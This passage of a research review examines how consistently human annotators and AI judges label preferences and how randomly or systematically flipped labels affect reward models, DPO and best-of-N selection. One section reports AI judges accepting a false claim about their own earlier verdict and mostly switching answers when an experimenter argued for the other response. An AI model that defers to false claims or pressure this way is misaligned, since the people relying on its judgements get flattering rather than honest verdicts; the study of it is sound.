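Selection may not explain the whole Estonian result. Gailit and colleagues later recruited a fourth annotator, whose ratings of all 1,000 texts correlated with those of the first three at between 0.627 and 0.675. On the 250 selected texts, the fourth annotator's ratings correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the second-round ratings of the two returning annotators, while those two sets of second-round ratings correlated with each other at 0.678. None of these ratings was used to choose the texts. The two returning annotators seem to have moved closer together for some reason other than selection, which would mean that their tendencies were not fixed either.

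The makeup of the batch is one possible reason. The returning annotators rated 250 mostly contested texts in one batch, whereas the fourth annotator saw the same texts scattered among 750 others. One annotator said in an interview that a run of subjective texts had made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next texts lower. Both annotators recognised some texts but did not recall how they had rated them, so memory is a less likely cause. A retest on a random sample of texts would help separate the effect of selecting mostly contested texts from a real change in standards.

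### Learning and drift

Practice can also change an annotator's standards. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who marked social influence techniques in AI-written dialogues. They chose from a list of 20 techniques, including flattery and showing disappointment to make someone feel guilty. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

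The summary figures barely changed between rounds. Annotators applied 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 in the second, and alpha between annotators went from 0.319 to 0.327, well within sampling error. But on average across the techniques, annotators repeated only 65% of their original labels. Alpha between a person's own two rounds averaged 0.442, which is higher than the agreement between people, as the rule for fixed tendencies predicts, but still low.

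Some of the changes look like learning. Annotators kept only 40.8% of their "liking" labels and often replaced this broad category with a more specific technique. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among the others stayed at about 0.29. Annotators also worked faster and reported more certainty, although neither proves that their answers were better. A question-and-answer session after the first round may have caused some of the changes.

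The team tried to check the labels' quality by using them to teach AI models. They put 30 labelled dialogues in the prompt of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, and measured how much its answers overlapped with the test labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.536 with examples from the second round and 0.521 with examples from the first. The same annotators had produced the test labels between the two rounds, so the small gain could mean that they had become better at the task, or only that they had settled into habits that also shaped the test labels.

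A test-retest score cannot show whether annotators have improved, because it falls both when they learn something and when they get tired.

Expertise does not guarantee stable labels either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them cannot be the cause. The study shows that one person's reading of a text can be stable in some respects and unstable in others, but it is weak evidence about preference labels in general because it covers a single reader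 on an unusually interpretive task.

### Repeated verdicts from AI judges

An AI judge is easier to retest than a person because it can judge the same pair any number of times and, in a fresh session, has no memory of its earlier verdicts. If the model, prompt and settings stay fixed, its repeated verdicts on that pair should be close to independent draws with fixed odds.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models as judges, three times each, on several benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, it reads two AI systems' answers in a conversation and picks the better system or declares a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's runs and its accuracy against human labels on SummaC.

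| Judge | Alpha across runs, SummaC | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The judges were less consistent on MT-Bench, the task closer to preference labelling. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations. When three verdicts are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs of runs differ, so any two runs differed on at least 26% of conversations, on average. That minimum is close to the rate at which the crowdworkers changed their own labels, though on a different task. Qwen3's alpha between its own runs was 0.563, not far above the 0.478 between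 different people on the same benchmark.

Newer models have been steadier on some tasks. Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their 1,000 Estonian texts three times, and the runs correlated at about 0.98. But the ratings of 146 texts varied by more than 10 points, and the ratings of 16 varied by more than 25. If a developer made preference labels by comparing the scores of two similar responses, a 10-point change in one score could easily flip a label. In the study of Sumerian myths, Shvets ran three 2026 model families ten times each. Their kappas for the narrative functions were between 0.50 and 0.85, much higher than the expert's. But the models' runs were close together and the expert's judgments were months apart, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

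Developers can remove most of the variation by switching off sampling, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that this lowered accuracy on SummaC by 0.2 to 0.7 points for all three judges. These losses were no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. Taking a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

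Switching off sampling also hides which items are contested. A judge that would choose A in 55% of sampled runs and one that would choose it in 99% may both return A every time. Both then have 100% self-agreement, though the first judge's preference for A is much weaker.

### Why a repeatable judgement can be wrong

Repeating a judgement reveals random error, which changes from one attempt to the next, but not an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that always chose the longer response would have perfect test-retest reliability but would be wrong whenever the shorter response was better.

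*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured AI judges' consistency separately from their agreement with people. Nine people scored 300 responses from GPT-2, a small early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each response three times with the same instructions. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. On average, LLaMA scored the responses 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen scored them almost 10 points higher.

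Noise in the human scores cannot explain much of this gap, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Both judges are small and old by 2026 standards, and the responses were unusually poor, so the judges' correlations do not show how well current judges perform. Still, in this experiment, the judge that repeated its own scores more often was further from the human scores.

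Low repeatability limits accuracy. If a judge's two-way verdicts flip on 26% of items between independent runs, the earlier conversion from flips to label noise implies that the judge can match a fixed set of correct answers at most about 85% of the time. A retest can therefore rule out high accuracy but not confirm it, since a judge that never flips may still be wrong on every item.

Asking the same question in a different form can expose some of the persistent errors. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model puts the person's limit at $180 for one hotel room and $240 for another, and both are on sale at the same price. The model should then also answer that the second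 room could become $60 more expensive before the person stopped preferring it. The researchers asked both kinds of question many times and compared the averages. They treated each response as the sum of three parts:

response = value from the best-fitting consistent set of preferences + persistent discrepancy + random error

Averaging many calls reduces the random error but not the persistent discrepancy. Ford and colleagues found large persistent discrepancies, particularly between the two forms of question. The test cannot show which answer, if either, matches what the person would actually pay. It also concerns prices, and labels for AI responses may behave differently. But the same distinction between random and persistent error applies to an AI judge that labels preference pairs. If the judge favours any response that mentions a pharmacist, it may choose the referral for the sedative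 user in all 50 runs, and the majority vote will have the same bias as the first verdict.

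## Whether the changes are random

The third premise is that some flips are not random. This matters because teams combine labels to remove errors, which works well only against some patterns of flips.

### Three patterns of flips

In the simplest pattern, every label is equally likely to change. An annotator who clicks the wrong button for one label in twenty will reverse easy and difficult judgements at the same rate, and in both directions.

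Flips can instead occur mostly on contested items. The label on the sedative pair, where 60% of annotators prefer the dosing schedule, flips far more often than the label on a pair where one response is plainly wrong. These flips go both ways, so the overall mix of labels hardly changes.

A change in how responses are presented can flip labels mostly in one direction. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new annotators rated AI responses that other people had already scored out of 100. Those who read the responses gave scores within half a point of the originals on average, while those who heard them as audio gave scores about seven points higher. A team that switched from text to audio between rounds could turn many "poor" labels into "good" ones and few the other way.

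Suppose 60% of annotators would judge a response harmful, and errors then reverse 20% of all labels regardless of direction. The share of harmful labels becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. "Harmful" is still the majority label, so a vote among enough annotators will produce it. This holds for any item with a majority, provided that errors are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half of the labels.

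Suppose errors turn 20% of the harmful labels into harmless ones and never do the reverse. The share of harmful labels falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. "Harmless" becomes the majority label, and extra votes only make that result more certain.

Errors cancel slowly on contested items, so a majority vote among a few people is barely more reliable than one person's label. When an item splits people exactly 50-50, there is no majority to find, and either label is equally likely however many people vote.

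### One annotator, similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not record real preferences and that the resulting errors are systematic. They looked for evidence in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to write their own prompts and rate AI responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately chosen as borderline, from 0 to 100.

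Neither dataset was designed as a retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the closest match. For PRISM, they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. In PluriHarms, nobody had rated an identical prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

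By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Neither figure is a flip rate. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses, which may have deserved different scores.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, and the researchers' finer classification counts these cases as consistent.

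They judged the prompts in the other three pairs to be equally harmful, despite their different wording.

| Subject of the pair | Mean harm rating, first prompt | Mean harm rating, second prompt | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts about a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
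| Two wordings of one dangerous request | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were rare on the harmless pair and common on the security pair, whose ratings averaged near the middle of the scale. If large differences were equally likely on every pair, the last column would be roughly constant. The differences on the security pair largely cancelled out, as expected for a contested item.

On the dangerous request, the average rating fell by 14.9 points from one wording to the other, so the individual changes did not cancel out. One annotator rated the two wordings 100 and 0. Even if every difference of more than 30 points was actually 100 points, the standard error of the average shift cannot be much above 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

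These results illustrate contested and directional patterns, but they come from only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Some annotators may have had a reason to consider one wording more dangerous. The test also changed the wording, so it does not show that labels would shift in one direction if people judged the same text again.

### Why someone might score the same thing differently

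Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, to approximate a retest more closely. The two scores in each pair differed by an average of 35 points, with a range of 15 to 90. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers because the task requires it | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
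| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever seems important | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects confusion or a failure to read carefully | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though here it has not fully settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

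The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time, as if many had no settled opinion to report. A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, contains some information. An annotator comparing the sedative responses might think mainly about seizures in one month and about the lack of a doctor in the next. Both concerns are real, but the label depends on which one the annotator has in mind.

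The researchers categorized the cases using their own reading of each exchange. They classed a case as a non-attitude when they could see no plausible reason for a preference, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into that category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

The 44 cases also can't show how often identical items receive different scores, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed. In a less selective check, the team that built PRISM had found 44 instances (the same number by coincidence) in which one participant rated identical responses to a prompt. The participant's scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different participants rated identical responses to the same prompt, their scores differed by an average of 35.4 points.

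That check probably makes people look too consistent, since nearly all the duplicates appeared together and participants could easily give them matching scores. But some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as separate occasions may also have appeared together. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model, and these could be identical. If some of the 44 conflicting pairs appeared on one screen, a careless movement of the slider is a more likely explanation for those conflicts than a change of mind.

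Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the objection that inattention explains their findings by arguing that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This reasonably answers the claim that a few careless workers cause the whole problem. It is less convincing for the greetings, because someone can pass an attention check and still pay little attention to a reply to "Hello".

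### What happens when a team drops inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To identify these annotators, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

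A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

This ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgements, because the prompts within a theme differ. PluriHarms includes both mild and severe requests by design. An annotator who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a severe one 90 adds more to the variance than one who gives both 60, although distinguishing between them may show better judgement.

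The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". The majority label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% appears to combine them. If so, dropping the less consistent half would flip only 11.3% of the labels.

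Even that figure is not a flip rate between two rounds, because no annotator judged anything twice. The majority changed because different people were voting, as it might if a team replaced lenient annotators with strict ones. Prompts with average ratings near 50 might also flip if the team dropped a random half of its annotators, so a fair test would subtract the flips that random removal causes.

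The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, the inconsistency ratio correlated with the mean harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

Part of this correlation may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's own baseline removes some of this effect, because the baseline shrinks too, but it helps little if the person rates near the top of the scale only in certain themes.

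Suppose two annotators agree about the order of five self-harm prompts and the distances between them, but one is 40 points stricter. The lenient annotator scores them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict annotator's scores would run from 100 to 140, but the scale stops at 100, so all five prompts get 100. If both annotators rate harmless prompts near zero, both have a baseline well above zero. The strict annotator then gets a ratio of 0 and the lenient one a higher ratio, although they are equally consistent. Repeating the analysis on themes rated near the middle of the scale would help show how much of the correlation remains.

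Even if the correlation is real, it would show only that annotators with low ratios tend to be stricter than other annotators, which matters when a team decides whom to hire or exclude. Flips are directional only if individual annotators drift towards "harmless" when they judge an item again, and a comparison between annotators would not show that.

Another objection is that better statistical models could correct for these errors. A reward model can allow for different error rates among annotators, and some training losses let the chance of a flipped label vary by item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their four categories need different remedies. A team should discard or give less weight to non-attitudes, fix the instructions or interface that cause measurement artifacts, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and keep genuine preferences. They also argue that standard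 noise models are poorly suited to directional errors. Their point about remedies holds even if the evidence that the errors are directional is weak, because a team cannot learn from an error rate whether its instructions need rewriting. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

### Disagreement as a difference of values

Many researchers think variation in labels should be preserved. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that datasets should preserve human label variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. The term covers legitimate disagreement but not mistakes such as misclicks. They recommend recruiting annotators who represent the intended population and publishing every annotator's label. On this view, a majority vote on the sedative pair discards the considered opinion of up to 40% of annotators.

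Some of the main evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. Annotators favoured opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases in which everyone had only a slight preference or none.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, annotators chose between a 356-word and a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace. Ambiguous requests contributed to 20% and 22% of the samples, respectively, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators'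 mistakes.

Their reward models mostly did not reflect these divisions. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.22 points when they were divided. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to favour one side's preference almost as strongly as one that all annotators shared.

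However, the study does not show that these tastes are stable. Reading two responses can reveal why people might disagree about them, but not whether each person would make the same choice next month. Someone with no firm view about length might choose the short necklace answer today and the long one later. In the crowdworker retest described earlier, this kind of inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between people, although its tasks were different.

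Other studies do find stable differences between people, though not always differences in values. In PluriHarms, annotators' measured traits, including education and experience of online abuse, explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. But safety models predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators, so people probably differ in lasting ways that the questionnaires didn't measure. Some of those differences could be habits in using the rating scale.

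Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether software could identify which of four annotators had written a label and a short explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50. The annotators had lasting habits, but some were writing habits, such as giving long explanations, and a person can keep a recognisable style while changing their labels.

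Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when they rated and ranked four models after the same conversations, their ratings and rankings put the same model first in only 68.8% of trials. The 92.0% may be too high, since it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement. Still, people may have lasting general preferences that they apply inconsistently to particular responses.

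### Telling unstable judgements from differing values

Since disagreement within a single round cannot settle the question, teams need further evidence. Four tests would help.

| Test | Expected if people hold different, stable values | Expected if judgements are unstable |
|---|---|---|
| The same people judge the same items weeks later | People repeat their own labels and still disagree with each other | People change their own labels nearly as often as they disagree with each other |
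| The team rewords the items without changing their meaning, or reverses the order of the responses | Most labels stay the same | Many labels change |
| People judge other items that raise the same issue | Each person's earlier labels predict their new ones | Earlier labels predict little |
| The form allows "no preference" or "unsure" | Few people choose it | Many people choose it |

An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can pass all four checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret such words. Written explanations can also help, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to reliably separate legitimate variation from error.

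A single item can also show both stable disagreement and random changes. Suppose eleven people judge the sedative pair. Four firmly prefer the schedule, four firmly prefer the referral, and three are undecided and choose at random each round. The eight firm labels reflect a real division of opinion and would not change. But the three undecided people determine the majority, so the majority label has a 50% chance of flipping between March and April.

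## Reward models trained on randomly flipped labels

If a label flips between March and April, the model trained on it may hardly change, because random errors can cancel out across thousands of pairs. The fourth premise, that reward models and policies pass on some of the flips, is therefore hardest to defend when the flips are random.

### Why random flips preserve the order of two responses

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B. With enough labels, a reward model should learn a margin of log(p / (1 − p)), because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that margin to p. Reannotation with the same p produces new labels but doesn't change the ideal margin.

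Now suppose that random errors also reverse each label with probability e, whatever the pair. The probability that a label favours A becomes

new p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

which rearranges to

new p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below one half, the new p is on the same side of one half as the old p. The response that most annotators prefer still gets most of the labels, so an ideal reward model still scores it higher.

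However, the margin shrinks. A margin of 2.0 corresponds to a p of about 0.88. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers p to about 0.73 and the margin to about 0.99.

| Margin without flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 5.0 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

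When a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, narrow margins shrink to about 1 − 2e times their original size. Wide margins shrink proportionally more, because the noise limits how certain the model can become. With 20% of labels flipped, even a pair on which everyone agrees gets a margin of at most log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for reward models and for the implicit margin in DPO. In its simulation of a single pair whose right answer was certain, the fitted probability settled near 1 − e, as the relation predicts.

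This result assumes that data are ample and that errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. If errors mostly turn "harmful" into "harmless", the order of the responses can reverse. Noise also makes a preference harder to detect. For a close pair, a noise rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed to identify the preferred response by about 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

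A smaller complication is that one score per response cannot match all the shrunken margins. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so A beats C by 4. With 20% of labels flipped, the ideal margins become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two add up to 1.97 rather than 1.32, so the reward model's scores can only approximate the three margins.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides some evidence on the need for ample data. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators, trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its labels, and used the small models to select from as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. With exact labels, the quality of the selected responses rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. The researchers then drew labels at random from the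 Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% differed from the exact ones. Quality followed the same curve, though less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out. The finding concerns the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced quality.

### What a smaller margin does to the policy

Halving every reward has no effect on best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. It does affect RLHF, because the ideal policy depends on r/β, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving r has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the starting model.

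Developers could compensate by lowering β or multiplying the rewards, but this cannot restore margins that have shrunk by different amounts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies another problem. When a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy tends to write, the training signal is weak and learning slows, even if the reward model ranks those responses accurately. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce different policies after the same amount of training.

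### Annotators who do not notice a swapped choice

In the first experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). One participant had chosen a response that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

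That participant was not typical, as only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 69 (34.5%) fitted the original choice, 71 were too vague to trace, and in 18 the participant pointed out the swap. Participants also saw only one response on the explanation page, whereas many professional annotation platforms keep both visible.

The 91% comes from swaps made after participants had chosen, so it measures whether people catch an error in the record of their choice. It is not a flip rate, because it does not show how often they would choose differently on another day. Participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more relevant to label noise.

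Wu also tried the swap on fifteen AI judges by telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some judges seem to have relied on their own written reasoning to spot the error. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only a choice, without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement was far more effective than the false claim. When the experimenter correctly stated the judge's choice but argued for the other response, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time.

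### How much noise halves the margin

For the main experiment, Wu randomly flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models on each version of the data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) three times. Every trained model was then tested on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

DeBERTa's average margin fell to half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. In the ideal calculation, every margin falls to half or less by 25%. Gemma's average margin took more flipped labels than that to halve, perhaps because its margins had not reached full size after one pass through the data, even with the original labels.

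Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the labelled winner higher, changed much less. With 10% of the labels flipped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, which few teams would notice. But the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 11% of the test pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Predictions that changed | From right to wrong | From wrong to right |
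|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 31% | 13% |

When 10% of the labels are flipped, the changes nearly cancel. Like an agreement statistic, accuracy can therefore stay almost steady while the model's answers to about a thousand test pairs change. Some of those changes may not be caused by the flipped labels, since two training runs on identical data can also rank close pairs differently.

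As more labels were flipped, the models mostly lost confidence rather than learning the wrong preferences. The share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% with the original labels to almost none when half the labels were flipped, while confident errors did not increase. Rewards also became more correlated with response length, reaching a rank correlation of 0.39 at 50% flips, when the labels contained no information about quality.

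More sensitive tests detect the damage. By comparing several models trained on each version of the data, Wu reliably detected flips in even 10% of the labels. Comparing a single model with one trained on the original labels detected the flips 64% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, and every time when 20% or more were flipped. A developer with only one set of labels has no reference model for this comparison.

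### Flips on close pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest margins or on those with the narrowest. Reversing the wide-margin labels left most of the signal intact in both architectures, while reversing the narrow-margin labels nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs after the narrow-margin reversal and on 23% after the wide-margin one.

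Wu explains this by arguing that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. The training loss partly supports this, since a correctly labelled clear pair barely changes the model. But Wang and colleagues point out that a reversed clear pair changes it the most, so the loss alone does not explain why reversing clear pairs did so little damage.

In an older experiment, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models with DPO on labels from a larger reward model. Noise that fell mostly on pairs with similar scores did about as much damage as uniform flips at the same noise rate.

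The likely reason is that the two experiments treated close pairs differently. Gao and colleagues drew each label at random, so the label on even the closest pair was at least as likely to be right as wrong. Wu reversed every label in the chosen 30%, which gave the model consistent evidence for the wrong answer. Ordinary reannotation is more like Gao's experiment, because many labels on contested pairs flip but the April labels are no more likely to be wrong than the March ones. Wu's result is closer to what might happen if new instructions reversed a whole class of close judgements.

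### Choosing and writing responses with a noisy reward

Wu then tested the DeBERTa or Gemma-style reward signal with best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models trained on flipped labels selected the ones they scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Selection with unflipped labels raised this score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, reaching zero at 50%. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as N, the number of responses it chose from, increased, so its scores alone would have suggested steady improvement.

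The gain must vanish at 50%, because those labels are random. The losses at lower rates are more informative, because uniformly smaller margins would not change which response wins. These losses therefore mean that the noise also changed how the responses were ranked. However, the referee learned from the same data as the models it judged, so it shares their biases and probably favours the model trained on unflipped labels. Both architectures are also far smaller than most production reward models, and Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

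Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a separate judge and trained policies as well as reward models. They mainly aimed to develop losses that correct for noise, but they also tested the standard methods. In the table, the reward model picks the best of 20 responses, while DPO trains the policy directly. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement. HH is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

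| Model and method | HH: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | TL;DR: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 |

For Llama on HH, DPO lost 5.0 points with the first 20% of labels flipped and another 10.6 with the next 20%. Best-of-20 selection lost 1.7 points and then another 8.6. The losses accelerate in most rows, which fits the calculation that the amount of data needed to detect a close preference grows slowly at first and then very fast as more labels are flipped. But the small Qwen model lost almost 8 points on HH when its reward model was trained with 20% of labels flipped, and at 40% its selections were worse than the starting model's default answers.

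Gao and colleagues also found that performance fell faster as noise increased. Below 30% noise, each extra ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, each extra ten points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Because a reward model defined the correct answers, the labels had no noise before any were flipped. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time.

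### Safety scores under random labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that seems reassuring about safety. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on seven-level labels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer the better of two responses.

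A random label on a seven-level scale often favours the right response by chance. If the true label favours A, a random one favours B only three times in seven. The second column therefore gives the published noise levels as reversals, so that they can be compared with the flips in the other experiments.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed, on average | Safety | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
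|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 44.1% | 66.8% |

Safety accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when half the labels were random, while accuracy on difficult chat fell by 9.2 points. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal. This is plausible because the comparison often depends on whether a response complies with a plainly harmful request. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, safety accuracy was still 81.5% with three quarters of the labels random.

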